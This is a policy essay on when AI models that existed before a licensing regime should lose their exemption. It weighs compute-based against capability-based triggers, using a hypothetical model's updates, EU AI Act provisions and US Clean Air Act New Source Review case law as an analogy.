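# Compute or capability: what should end the exemption of existing AI models from licensing

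## What the exemption for existing AI models is and what can end it

Grandfathering exempts what already exists from a new rule. For example, an old house may keep a staircase that the current building code would forbid in a new one. In AI policy, grandfathering matters mainly for proposals to license advanced models. Under a licensing regime, a developer would need a regulator's approval to train or release a sufficiently advanced model, and would then have continuing duties such as testing and incident reporting. The full licence is the complete set of approvals and duties that a newly trained model would face. Such a regime might exempt models that developers had already trained when it began. But developers keep changing their models after release, so the exemption needs a trigger, an event or measurement that ends it and brings in the full licence.

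No international licensing regime for AI models is in force. The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models must meet documentation, testing and notification requirements, but they don't need permission to release a model. The Act temporarily exempts older models and systems, so its drafters had to decide when those exemptions end.

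### Why exempt anything

The usual argument for exempting existing models is that developers trained them, and customers built products on them, under the law as it stood, so a retroactive rule would upset plans that were lawful when made. It also seems unfair to hold developers to duties they could not have known about. EU legislators gave similar reasons for exempting older high-risk systems. *Recital 177*, on the European Commission's website, lists legal certainty, time for operators to adapt and continuity of use. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, defends the parallel exemption for general-purpose models on the grounds that compliance takes time and effort.

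Redoing the work on a trained model can also be enormously expensive. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not require the developer of an older model to retrain it, or make it unlearn material, if past actions cannot be undone, if some information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must disclose and justify each such gap.

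These reasons concern finished work, regardless of how dangerous the model is, and they weaken as the developer adds to that work. A developer that retrains its exempt model a year into the regime already knows the rules and can plan the new work around them.

The exemption has to survive some updates and not others. A hospital that relies on a model also relies on repairs to it, but if any change ended the exemption, the developer would have a reason to leave a security hole open.

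### One exempt model, one year of updates

Heron is an imaginary AI model that serves as an example here. Like other language models, it consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Its developer began with pre-training, the first large training run on general data, and then did post-training, which is all the later training that refines the model. Some post-training uses examples of good answers, and some is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

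Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that all this took. Heron's pre-training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its post-training 0.5 × 10²⁵, so its training compute was 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the regime began on 1 January. The January version and its measured capabilities are the baseline for judging later versions. Over the following year the developer makes five changes.

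| Month | Change | Added training compute | Share of January total | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Post-training to refuse requests for malicious software | 10²² FLOP | 0.02% | More refusals, no new abilities |
| April | Further pre-training on recent documents and on languages that Heron handled badly | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20% | Current facts and better Finnish, no gain on hard tasks |
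| July | Reinforcement learning on programming problems | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2% | Solves many programming tasks that it used to fail |
| October | A new scaffold with a command line, a web browser and a file for notes | None | 0% | Works alone through day-long jobs, including the search for flaws in other people's software |
| December | Storing the weights at lower precision | None | 0% | About the same ability at lower running cost |

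A scaffold is the software, tools and prompts around a model that affect its performance without changing the model itself. Heron's weights were the same before and after the October change.

### Two families of trigger and two errors

An input-based trigger depends on what the developer did to the model, such as how much training compute it added or whether it changed the architecture (the network's internal layout). A capability-based trigger depends on a measured gain in what the model can do.

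Suppose the regime ends an exemption once a single update adds 10% to a model's training compute. Heron then loses its exemption with the April update, which brought newer facts and better Finnish. A competitor with an identical model makes only the July and October changes, which add 2%. It stays exempt, even though its model can now search for software flaws on its own. Any trigger can produce both errors, ending the exemption for a harmless change and keeping it for a model that has become much more capable.

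Lowering the threshold to 1% would catch the July update, but it would still miss October's and would catch many more harmless updates like April's. Cumulative counting, which adds up all changes since January, brings Heron to 22%, nearly all of it from the April update. A capability-based trigger with a good programming test would let the April update pass and catch July's. It would catch October's only if testers ran Heron inside the new scaffold. If they tested the bare model, they would find no change since July. The result therefore depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance.

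Heron's numbers are invented to produce these errors, so they are no evidence of how often either one occurs. There is at least anecdotal evidence for the second error. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post by lawyers on the blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives a first-hand report of institutions fine-tuning downloadable models (training them a little further) with a rapid and material effect on capability. The data sets were not especially large, and the compute was far below a third of the original model's, the threshold at which EU guidance treats an outsider's modification as significant. The post gives no figures and names no models, and a material gain in a bank's document processing may not matter to a safety regulator.

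The two errors also harm different people. If a trigger fires for a harmless change, the developer pays for a licensing process that finds nothing and may delay its next update, which could be a safety fix. If a trigger fails to fire when it should, the public bears a risk that nobody has assessed. In a case like Heron's October change, the second error looks clearly worse. Ordinary patches and refreshes can only lead to the first error, but there are probably many more of them.

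### The exemption in EU law

Under Article 111(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, providers that placed a general-purpose AI model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a provider is, roughly, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For newer models, the duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. The duties include technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack.

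The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus. It is Regulation 2026/1744 and appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It took effect three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces paragraph 2 of Article 111, on high-risk systems, and adds a paragraph 4, which gives older generators of synthetic images, sound, video and text until 2 December 2026 to meet the Act's rules on marking their output. It does not change paragraph 3, so the date of 2 August 2027 stands.

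The exemption for general-purpose models therefore ends on a fixed date, and nothing in the paragraph ends it sooner. The European Commission's guidelines extend the exemption over a model's "entire lifecycle", which they define as everything the provider does to the model after the start of the large pre-training run, whether before or after release. The Commission's stated reason is that techniques such as merging the weights of several models make it hard to tell where one model stops and the next begins. On this reading, all five of Heron's updates would leave its exemption intact. It seems that an update many times larger would too, provided that the developer did not start again with a new pre-training run. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces these duties.

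This leniency applies only to the original provider. An outsider who significantly modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, and would then presumably be placing a new model on the market, with no exemption. The original provider and an outsider could therefore do the same training on the same old model and have different duties. This is an odd way to track risk, though it may be a sensible way to allocate responsibility along a supply chain, which was the Commission's aim.

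An exemption that expires after two years allows at most two years of unassessed improvement. An exemption with no expiry date has no such limit, so a regime that grants one must rely on its trigger to end it.

EU law contains something like a trigger for general-purpose models. A model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong to the class with "systemic risk", which carries heavier duties. Its provider may argue, with benchmark results and other evidence, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the class. The provider must notify the Commission again if any of the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. The exemption therefore depends on evidence about capability, and a provider can lose it when that evidence goes out of date. The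 Commission decides case by case, and no number defines a substantial change.

### The test for high-risk systems

By contrast, the AI Act sets no general end date for the exemption of existing high-risk AI systems, which are those in uses such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, or in products that already fall under safety law. Under the amended Article 111(2), a system on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply stays exempt unless it undergoes "significant changes" in its design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. The Omnibus moved the cut-off from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so the exempt group is still growing.

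*Recital 177* equates a significant change, in substance, with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines in Article 3(23). *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, covers a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Under *Recital 128*, also on the Commission's site, a system changed in this way counts as new and needs a new assessment.

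This rule depends on whether a system still meets the requirements and keeps its purpose, so it is not a compute rule and not quite a capability rule. A system could become far better at its job and pass, or fail without any further training. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants. The personnel department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor supplied. This may change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE proposes that regulators sort changes by where they occur: in the model, in the surrounding system (tools, data sources, agent scaffolding, prompts), in the safeguards, or in the arrangements for human oversight. Heron's October change was to the surrounding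 system, so a count of training compute would not register it.

The test is attractive for a licensing regime because it lets planned updates through, but it needs an earlier assessment to compare against. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have none, because nobody assessed them for a defined purpose. The problem is worse for a grandfathered model, which was exempt from assessment, so there is no record of which changes its developer foresaw. A regime using a test like Article 3(23) would have to require some measurement of each exempt model at the start, which slightly narrows the exemption.

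### Arguments made for a different question

Most of the available arguments about compute and capability concern which models to regulate in the first place. The European Commission, for example, uses training compute to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its indicative threshold is 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission uses compute because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission also argues in its guidelines that developers plan their compute in advance and so know before training starts whether they will cross a threshold.

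Some of this also applies to ending an exemption. A developer knows how much compute it plans to use for an update, just as it does for a new model. But the claim that compute tracks capability rests on comparisons between whole models, often of very different sizes, while a trigger depends on how a particular kind of update changes a single model. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP usually yields a more capable model than training with 10²³, but that doesn't show what an extra 2% of reinforcement learning will do.

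Arguments for capability tests do not automatically apply to ending the exemption either. The EU test for "high-impact capabilities" compares a model with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that bar to rise. An exempt model could improve a great deal and still be below the bar, or stay the same and drop out of the top group because other models had improved. The test therefore does not measure how much the model itself has changed.

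Exempting old models but not new ones from licensing also gives developers a reason to keep building on the old ones. The closest precedent for this problem is the US Clean Air Act, which exempts old industrial plants from its permit rules for new plants until a change to a plant increases its emissions.

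## How the Clean Air Act decides when an old plant loses its exemption

Congress passed the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, in 1963 and rewrote much of it in 1970 and 1977. The 1970 amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission limits for new industrial plants, called new source performance standards. The 1977 amendments added New Source Review, a permit programme for large new and modified plants, in roughly its present form. Both programmes exempted existing plants, mostly because fitting pollution controls to an old boiler costs far more than designing them into a new one.

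A New Source Review permit is slow and expensive to get. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to national air rules, described the requirements in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (28 July 2026, published on FindLaw). Where the air meets national limits, the owner must use the best available control technology, show that the plant will not push pollution over those limits, and go through a public hearing. Where the air already fails the limits, the plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate. Owners of old plants therefore have a strong reason to keep their work from counting as a "modification", the Act's term for a change that ends the exemption.

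### The definition

Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of performance for new stationary sources* (section 7411(a)(4) of Title 42), a physical change to a source of pollution, or a "change in the method of operation," is a modification if it "increases the amount of any air pollutant emitted" or makes the source emit a pollutant it did not emit before. The same section treats a modified source as a new one.

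The definition therefore has two parts, and a plant loses its exemption only if it meets both. An old boiler that pollutes more only because it is wearing out has not changed in the legal sense. A refit that leaves emissions unchanged isn't a modification either. In AI licensing terms, the first part resembles an input-based trigger and the second a capability-based one.

If a licensing regime copied this wording, Heron's February update (training to refuse requests for malicious software) would be a change without an increase, so Heron would keep its exemption. July's programming update would be both a change and an increase, so it would end the exemption. October's new scaffold would also end it, because the statute covers changes in how a plant operates as well as changes to the plant itself. April's update is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether better Finnish counts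 as a relevant increase.

For the performance standards, a plant is new if work on it began after the EPA published the standard, or after the EPA published the proposal if that came first. An owner therefore can't escape the standard by rushing to start work once the proposal is out. AI developers would have a reason to rush training runs if an exemption depended on the date a final rule appeared.

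Most of the litigation has been about how much each half of the test matters. If nearly all work at a plant counts as routine upkeep, few projects ever reach the emissions half. But if nearly all work counts as a change, whether a plant loses its exemption depends on how one calculates emissions.

### Which work counts as a change

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, a physical or operational change does not include routine maintenance, repair and replacement, a change of ownership, some switches of fuel, or an increase in operating hours or production rate (unless a permit forbids the increase). The regulations do not define "routine", but since the late 1980s the EPA has judged it by the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. It developed this approach in a dispute with the Wisconsin Electric Power Company, which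 wanted to replace major parts of ageing generating units and keep them running past their planned retirement. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that this work was not routine.

In 1999 the EPA began suing coal-fired power companies over work they had done years earlier. In *EPA's NSR Enforcement Policy* (2006), a paper for the conservative legal association the Federalist Society, Rivkin, Casey and DeLaquil call this a break with more than twenty years of agency practice. The Justice Department denied that the EPA had changed its position.

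In August 2003, two of these cases produced opposite readings of the same regulation within three weeks. In Ohio, a federal judge considering eleven projects at Ohio Edison's Sammis plant agreed with the EPA that work must be routine for the individual generating unit. A unit may need a given major component replaced only once or twice in its life, so the projects were not routine. In North Carolina, another judge considering Duke Energy's replacement of boiler tubes asked what is routine in the industry as a whole. Nearly every coal plant replaces such parts at some point, so this reading exempts far more work. Ohio Edison agreed in 2005 to spend about $1.1 billion, mainly on pollution controls, while Duke's case went to the Supreme Court on the emissions half of the test.

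The same disagreement arises with AI. Reinforcement learning on programming problems is routine in the industry, since every large developer does it, but Heron underwent it only once and gained new abilities from it. An exemption for "routine updates" would need to specify whether an update is compared with industry practice or with the model's own history. The industry comparison would probably exempt most of the updates that worry people.

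The EPA tried to replace the case-by-case judgment with a cost threshold. Under its equipment-replacement rule of October 2003, replacing a component with an equivalent one automatically counted as routine if the job cost no more than 20 per cent of the cost of replacing the whole process unit, left the unit's basic design unchanged and kept it within its existing emission limits. For a generating unit that would cost $500 million to replace, a $100 million job that met the other two conditions would have been routine, even if it let the unit run and pollute far more each year.

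The rule never took effect. The D.C. Circuit suspended it in December 2003 and struck it down in March 2006, in New York v. EPA. Because the statute covers "any" physical change that raises emissions, the court held that the agency could not exempt such changes just because they are cheap. The older, vaguer exclusion for routine work stayed in force.

This ruling is about the wording of one statute, so it doesn't show that a 20 per cent safe harbour is bad policy. A legislature could include one in an AI licensing law. But the practical objection also applies to AI models. Cost measures how big a job is, and a small job can have a large effect. Heron's July update, for example, added only 2 per cent to its training compute.

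Under the performance standards, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) exempts the addition of a system whose primary function is to reduce air pollutants, unless it replaces a better one. The D.C. Circuit struck down a similar EPA exemption from New Source Review in 2005. Equipment that removes one pollutant can produce more of another, and the statute again covers an increase in "any" pollutant. Regulators who license AI models would be tempted to exempt safety updates in the same way, and would then have to decide how to treat an update that combines safety training with capability training.

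### Half the cost of a new plant

Under the EPA's reconstruction rule, 40 CFR 60.15, an existing facility becomes subject to the Clean Air Act's performance standards if the new components cost more than half of what a comparable new facility would cost, and if meeting the standards is technologically and economically feasible. For the $500 million generating unit, the threshold is $250 million. The rule applies regardless of any change in the emission rate, so it can cover a rebuild that makes the plant cleaner.

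The reasoning seems to be that a half-new plant is effectively a new plant, and that an owner already spending that much can add modern controls at reasonable cost. This trigger is purely input-based. Its weakness is that it can catch expensive work that didn't raise emissions, whereas the 20 per cent rule would have let through cheap work that did. Because an owner could stay below half by spreading the work over several projects, some of the standards for particular industries add projects together. The one for oil refineries counts components replaced under programmes that begin within any two-year period.

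New Source Review does not use reconstruction as a trigger. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reconstructed unit can count as an existing one if it does the same job as the old unit and keeps the same basic design. The owner may then compare past emissions with realistic future emissions. For a new unit, the comparison uses the most the unit could emit. A rebuilt boiler can therefore count as existing under New Source Review even if it counts as new under the New Source Performance Standards.

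The nearest equivalent for AI is a rule that counts added training compute as a share of the original compute. The EU's one-third threshold for outsiders who modify a model is an example. Like the reconstruction rule, it requires no test of the result.

### Pounds per hour or tons per year

A coal boiler might emit 1,000 pounds (half a US ton) of sulphur dioxide for every hour it runs. Leaking tubes keep it out of action for much of the year. If the owner replaces them, the boiler can run for more hours.

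| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions per hour | 1,000 lb | 1,000 lb |
| Hours of operation per year | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Emissions per year | 3,000 tons | 3,500 tons |

The repair leaves the boiler's hourly emissions unchanged but raises its annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 500 tons, more than twelve times the 40-ton threshold for New Source Review. The boiler emits 40 tons in 80 hours, so preventing just over three days of breakdowns a year is enough to require a permit, unless the repair counts as routine.

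The performance standards use the hourly test and New Source Review uses the annual one, although both programmes rely on the same statutory definition. The hourly test measures the equipment's emission rate while it is running, whereas the annual test is closer to measuring what people nearby breathe. It seems reasonable for a programme about equipment to use the hourly test and for one about air quality to use the annual test, but utilities argued that a single definition must have a single meaning.

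This was the dispute in Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes at its coal plants in the Carolinas, partly so that the units could run longer each day. The trial judge held that the comparison of emissions must assume constant operating hours, and by that measure emissions had not increased. In 2005 the appeals court also ruled for Duke, reasoning that "modification" had to mean the same thing in both programmes.

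The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States as Respondent Supporting Petitioners* argued to the Supreme Court that reading an hourly test into the New Source Review regulations would amount to striking them down, because they refer repeatedly to actual emissions, measure them in tons per year and never mention an hourly rate. Under the Act, only the D.C. Circuit can strike them down, and only in a challenge to the rule itself. Duke had warned that the annual test would repeatedly subject a plant to review during its life. The brief replied that work escaped review if it was routine, if it restored a temporarily disabled unit, if annual emissions did not rise, or if the increase was not significant or was offset by reductions elsewhere.

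In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for the government, holding that the EPA could give the same statutory word different meanings in different programmes and that the regulations could not be read as setting an hourly test. The Court did not hold that the Act requires an annual test, and the government itself had said it was free to adopt another reasonable one. The EPA had proposed an hourly test for power plants in 2005 but never made it final. The government had sued Duke in 2000, and the case was settled in 2015.

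Duke had also argued that it did the work in full view of the regulators. The brief replied that knowing about a maintenance project is not enough to determine whether it is a major modification. It quoted testimony that an inspector could not tell by looking at a boiler whether it needed a permit. That depends on a calculation involving operating hours and tons of emissions, and the owner has most of the data.

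### The baseline and the forecast

An annual test compares two periods, and the regulations give owners some choice about both. For a power plant, the baseline is the average annual emission rate over any 24 consecutive months that the owner picks from the five years before construction. Owners in other industries may pick from the previous ten years. Owners may pick different months for different pollutants, but they must subtract any emissions that exceeded a legal limit at the time.

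This choice can decide whether a repair needs a permit. Suppose the boiler in the example ran for 7,000 hours a year four years ago and dropped to 6,000 as its tubes wore out. If the owner picks the earlier period, the baseline is 3,500 tons, and the repair causes no increase over it. The rule has a fair basis, because demand for electricity varies and a single bad year would be a misleading baseline. But it also lets an owner restore a worn-out plant to its best recent performance without a permit.

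The owner then has to forecast emissions before starting work. The forecast is the highest annual figure expected in any of the next five years, or ten if the project increases the unit's capacity and full use would produce a significant increase in emissions. The owner subtracts any emissions that the unit could already have accommodated during the baseline period and that are unrelated to the project. The regulations give growth in demand as an example of an unrelated cause.

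In the boiler example, suppose the owner forecasts 7,000 hours and argues that customers want more electricity anyway. The owner can subtract emissions from the extra hours only if the unrepaired boiler could have run them and the repair isn't the reason for them. If the unrepaired boiler could have run for 6,600 hours, at most 600 of the extra 1,000 hours qualify, which is 300 tons. The remaining 200 tons exceed the threshold, so the owner needs a permit. If the owner can show that the boiler could have run for 6,950 hours, the owner can subtract up to 475 tons. Subtracting all of it leaves 25 tons, which is below the threshold, so the owner doesn't need a permit.

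DTE Energy, a Michigan utility, made a forecast of this kind in 2010 before replacing boiler parts at its Monroe plant. It predicted thousands of tons of additional pollution a year, attributed all of it to demand growth and began work without a permit. The EPA sued. The trial court held that the agency had to wait to see whether emissions rose. In 2013 the federal appeals court for the region disagreed. It ruled that owners do not need approval for their forecasts, but that the EPA may sue if a forecast breaks the rules for making one.

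The trial court ruled for DTE again, and in 2017 a divided appeals court reversed it a second time. The plant's emissions had not increased by then, but the case continued because New Source Review requires a permit before construction, and an owner who should have applied for one is at fault even if emissions do not rise. The dissenting judge argued that the ruling gave the EPA a veto over forecasts that the regulations leave to owners. DTE settled in 2020.

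The EPA restored a 2017 policy on 15 September 2025, according to the National Law Review (2026). Under that policy, it generally does not "second-guess" an owner's forecast. An agency policy cannot overturn the DTE rulings, and a later administration could drop it.

Under the regulations, a project that causes a significant increase in emissions is a major modification, whatever the owner predicted. In 2026 a federal court in Michigan imposed a $100 million penalty on EES Coke Battery, a plant in the DTE group, for violating New Source Review, and held affiliated companies liable along with the owner.

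A developer of an exempt AI model would find forecasting harder. An engineer can estimate a boiler's extra running hours from its breakdown records, but nobody has an equally dependable way to predict which tasks a model will be able to do after more reinforcement learning. However, the developer can test the changed model before releasing it, so a rule for AI could base the decision on those tests and rely much less on forecasts than the Clean Air Act does.

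### Adding changes together and subtracting them

Under Alabama Power v. Costle, a 1979 D.C. Circuit decision, a project at an existing plant requires a permit only if it results in a net increase in emissions across the whole plant. The EPA applies this test in two steps. At Step One, it determines whether the project would by itself cause a significant increase. If so, at Step Two it adds the plant's other increases and decreases within a window that begins five years before construction. Those decreases count only if they are enforceable in practice.

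Step Two counts emissions changes cumulatively, but a project that stays below the threshold at Step One never reaches Step Two. An owner could in principle carry out one project that adds 30 tons of sulphur dioxide a year, then another that adds 30 more, and need no permit for either. To address this, the EPA treats "substantially related" activities as one project. That test appears only in an interpretive rule, which does not bind state agencies that run their own approved programmes.

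Until recently, the EPA's policy was to count only increases at Step One. In 2018 the agency decided that decreases should count there too, if they belonged to the same project, and it wrote this into a regulation in 2020 under the name "project emissions accounting". Environmental groups argued that owners could bundle unrelated work to bring a project below the threshold. The court's opinion on FindLaw illustrates the worry with an imaginary plant that makes three changes, against a threshold of 40 tons:

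| Change | Effect on annual emissions |
|---|---|
| First physical change | +30 tons |
| Second physical change | +60 tons |
| Operational change | −25 tons |

Under the old policy, the second change would go to Step Two. Under the new one, the owner may combine it with the operational change if the two are one project, for a net increase of 35 tons. The first change, at 30 tons, is a separate project. Neither project reaches 40 tons, so neither needs a permit, although together they raise the plant's emissions by 65 tons.

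Duke's Marshall plant in North Carolina is an example of how the rule works. The figures come from *Declaration of Katie McClintock* (McClintock 2025), which the environmental groups filed in the case. McClintock was an air enforcement officer at the EPA for 19 years and now works as a consultant for the Southern Environmental Law Center, so this is one side's evidence, though she takes the tonnages from Duke's own permit application.

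Duke received a permit in December 2024 to build two gas-and-oil turbines beside its four coal boilers. Each year, the turbines and their equipment could emit 426 tons of nitrogen oxides (the threshold is 40), 147 tons of sulphur dioxide (threshold 40) and 316 tons of carbon monoxide (threshold 100). Duke planned to retire two of the coal boilers and subtracted their emissions at Step One. As a result, the project needed no New Source Review permit, and the turbines did not have to meet the standard of best available control technology.

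The permit requires the two boilers to close after the turbines begin commercial operation, but sets no deadline. McClintock points out that Duke would comply by closing them a day or 75 years later. Even after they close, the plant will emit 22 tons more particulate matter and 33 tons more volatile organic compounds a year, just under the thresholds of 25 and 40 tons. She lists no net increase for nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide, so the swap presumably does reduce those eventually. McClintock objects to the period when the boilers and turbines both run, and to the loss of controls that would have made the new turbines cleaner.

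Owners also postpone planned closures. The owner of the Mill Creek plant in Kentucky avoided review of a new gas unit by relying on the planned closure of two coal boilers. A year after getting the permit, it proposed to keep one of the boilers running for another four years.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the environmental groups' challenge in July 2026. It reasoned that a project whose decreases cancel its increases does not increase emissions, so it is not a modification. The court also accepted the EPA's view that existing rules and the threat of enforcement were enough to deter improper bundling. But it ruled only on the regulation as written. Under Alabama Power, a decrease must be "substantially contemporaneous" with the increase it offsets. The court said that some applications of the rule might fail that test, and left those for later cases. Its example of delayed closures was the Tennessee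 Valley Authority's Cumberland plant, not Marshall, so the legality of Marshall's permit remains undecided.

Licensing rules for AI would also have to define what counts as one change. If a developer combines training that makes a model better at programming with training that makes it refuse more requests, the combined update might show no change on a test of harmful behaviour. The refusal training can be undone later, just as a boiler can keep running after its promised closing date.

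### The hourly test in Congress

The dispute over whether to measure hourly or annual emissions has moved to Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), or H.R. 161, would count a change as an emissions increase only if the plant's maximum achievable hourly rate is higher afterwards than in any hour of the previous ten years. The boiler in the example would need no permit for its new tubes, despite the additional 500 tons. A boiler whose rate had fallen to 800 pounds an hour before repairs restored it to 1,000 would not need one either.

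The bill keeps the annual test for New Source Review as a second condition, so a plant would lose its exemption only if both its hourly and its annual emissions increased. It also exempts changes designed to improve reliability or safety or to cut pollution per unit of output, unless the EPA finds that the higher hourly rate would harm health or the environment. A more efficient boiler pollutes less per unit of output, but it may well run more and pollute more in total.

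A House committee approved the bill in January 2026 as part of a package. The law firm Baker Botts' *House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments* (2026) argues that it would make permitting more predictable but will be hard to pass because of narrow majorities in Congress. The National Law Review still listed it as a committee-approved bill in the autumn.

Congress has passed a separate, much larger permitting bill. The House approved it 249 to 176, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. It doesn't appear to change New Source Review, based on the contents list of the substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026). Its environment division covers environmental reviews, clean water, endangered species and nuclear licensing. H.R. 161 will lapse if Congress does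 not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

### Whether the exemption was ever meant to end

These disputes reflect a disagreement about the purpose of New Source Review. According to Rivkin and colleagues, the EPA's enforcement lawyers believe that old plants received a limited grace period that ended long ago, and that the programme should force them to install modern controls. Rivkin and colleagues argue that the programme manages the growth in pollution that comes with new construction. In their view, an old plant should be able to run as designed for as long as its owner can maintain it, and should need a permit only if work on it makes it the functional equivalent of a new plant.

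They support this partly with history, arguing that for more than twenty years the EPA asked whether a change altered a plant's fundamental operating parameters, and that Congress knew this when it wrote the 1977 amendments. They also point out that old plants are subject to many other air rules, some of which cut pollution more cheaply, and that states can choose the cheapest reductions. Owners may let plants decay if repairs risk years of litigation, they predict, and economists have since tested this on plant data.

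The courts have accepted only some of this. In 2007, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the performance standards and New Source Review must share one test. In Alabama Power, the D.C. Circuit wrote that Congress meant to grandfather existing plants, but that the modification provisions show this is not a "perpetual immunity". That suggests it would be wrong to read the law so that almost no plant ever loses its exemption, though it doesn't settle how easily a plant should lose it.

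For AI, the most important point is probably that exempt plants remain subject to other rules. An old power plant without a New Source Review permit still has to obey limits in its state's air plan. The statute also lets regulators set standards for existing plants for some pollutants, taking into account how long a plant has left to run. A plant that wrongly keeps its exemption is therefore still regulated, though more lightly. Whether the same is true of an exempt AI model depends on what else the licensing regime requires of it. If exemption means no testing and no incident reporting, getting the trigger right matters much more than it does under the Clean Air Act.

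### From plants to models

Most parts of the legal test have a fairly close counterpart for AI models.

| Clean Air Act | AI licensing regime |
|---|---|
| Existing plant | Model that the developer trained before the regime began |
| New Source Review permit | Full licence |
| Physical change | Further training or a changed architecture |
| Change in the method of operation | New scaffold or tools around the same weights |
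| Increase in emissions | Measured gain in capability |
| Pollutant that the plant did not emit before | Dangerous ability that the baseline lacked |
| Routine maintenance, repair and replacement | Bug fixes, security patches and small refreshes |
| Reconstruction at half the cost of a new facility | Added training compute above a set share of the original |
| Emissions per hour | What the model can do in a single attempt |
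| Emissions per year | Total effect of the model across all its use |
| Longer hours or growing demand | More users or more copies of an unchanged model |
| Emissions that the unit could already have accommodated | Abilities that the baseline had but testers had not brought out |
| 24-month baseline | Stored baseline version and its test results |
| 40-ton threshold | Smallest gain that counts |
| Step Two's five-year window | Cumulative counting |
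| Forecast before construction | Developer's prediction before training |

The baseline is easier to establish for AI in one respect. Nobody can run a boiler again as it was four years ago, so owners and regulators argue over old records. A developer can keep Heron's January weights, and testers can run the January and October versions side by side with the same tools. They could also find abilities in the January version that nobody noticed at the time, which would help them distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in testing. This works only if the regime requires developers to keep the old version.

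The comparison between emissions and capability fails because capability scores have no common unit. A monitor in the chimney can measure emissions, and a ton of sulphur dioxide from one boiler is the same as a ton from another. The law can therefore add up a plant's changes, subtract the emissions of a closed unit and apply one threshold to every plant in the country. By contrast, if Heron goes from solving 40 per cent of a set of programming tasks to solving 60 per cent, the 20-point gain applies only to those tasks, and on harder ones it might be 2 points. The developer also can't offset the gain with worse results in chemistry, because losing chemistry skill doesn't make the model less helpful to someone who wants to break into a computer network.

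A model's score on a capability test depends on how thoroughly the testers elicit its abilities, whereas a boiler's emissions don't depend on the inspector's effort. Parties have litigated for decades over which hours, years and projects to count under the Clean Air Act, even though they could usually agree on what a ton of pollution was.

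## The case for triggers based on compute or architecture

Unlike capability scores, training compute has a common unit, FLOP. A regulator can add up the FLOP used to update a model over a year, compare the total with that of the original training run, and apply the same threshold to every developer. Most of the other arguments for input-based triggers follow from this.

The developer also knows early how much compute an update will use, because it largely decides the amount itself. The owner of a coal boiler, by contrast, has to forecast emissions that depend partly on breakdowns and the demand for electricity. If the threshold is 10% and Heron's developer plans an April run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it knows in March that the run will end the exemption. It can apply for the licence early, shrink the run or cancel it. EU law already relies on developers knowing their compute in advance. The European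 Commission tells providers to estimate their training compute before starting the large pre-training run, and to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

Early knowledge also matters for safety, because testers can measure an ability only after training has produced it. If they find in July that Heron has become dangerous, its new weights are already on the developer's servers, where staff can use them and a thief could copy them. A compute trigger lets the review start before the new abilities exist. This is probably the best argument for compute, at least for a regime meant to address risks from models inside the company as well as released ones.

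A compute trigger also needs no test. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) called benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) "still too immature" to decide reliably which models count as general-purpose. The Commission also wanted a criterion that small companies could check for themselves, and it called training compute the best metric available for legal certainty. However, the final guidelines say the Commission may consider benchmarks in future.

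Legal certainty matters a great deal when developers can be fined for mistakes. Simmons & Simmons argued in July 2025 that any line between minor and substantial modifications risked being arbitrary and hard to apply, and that the EU should therefore exempt every modified version of an exempt model. A numerical threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be easier to apply. A developer could tell which side of it an update falls on, whereas power companies could not tell which maintenance counted as "routine".

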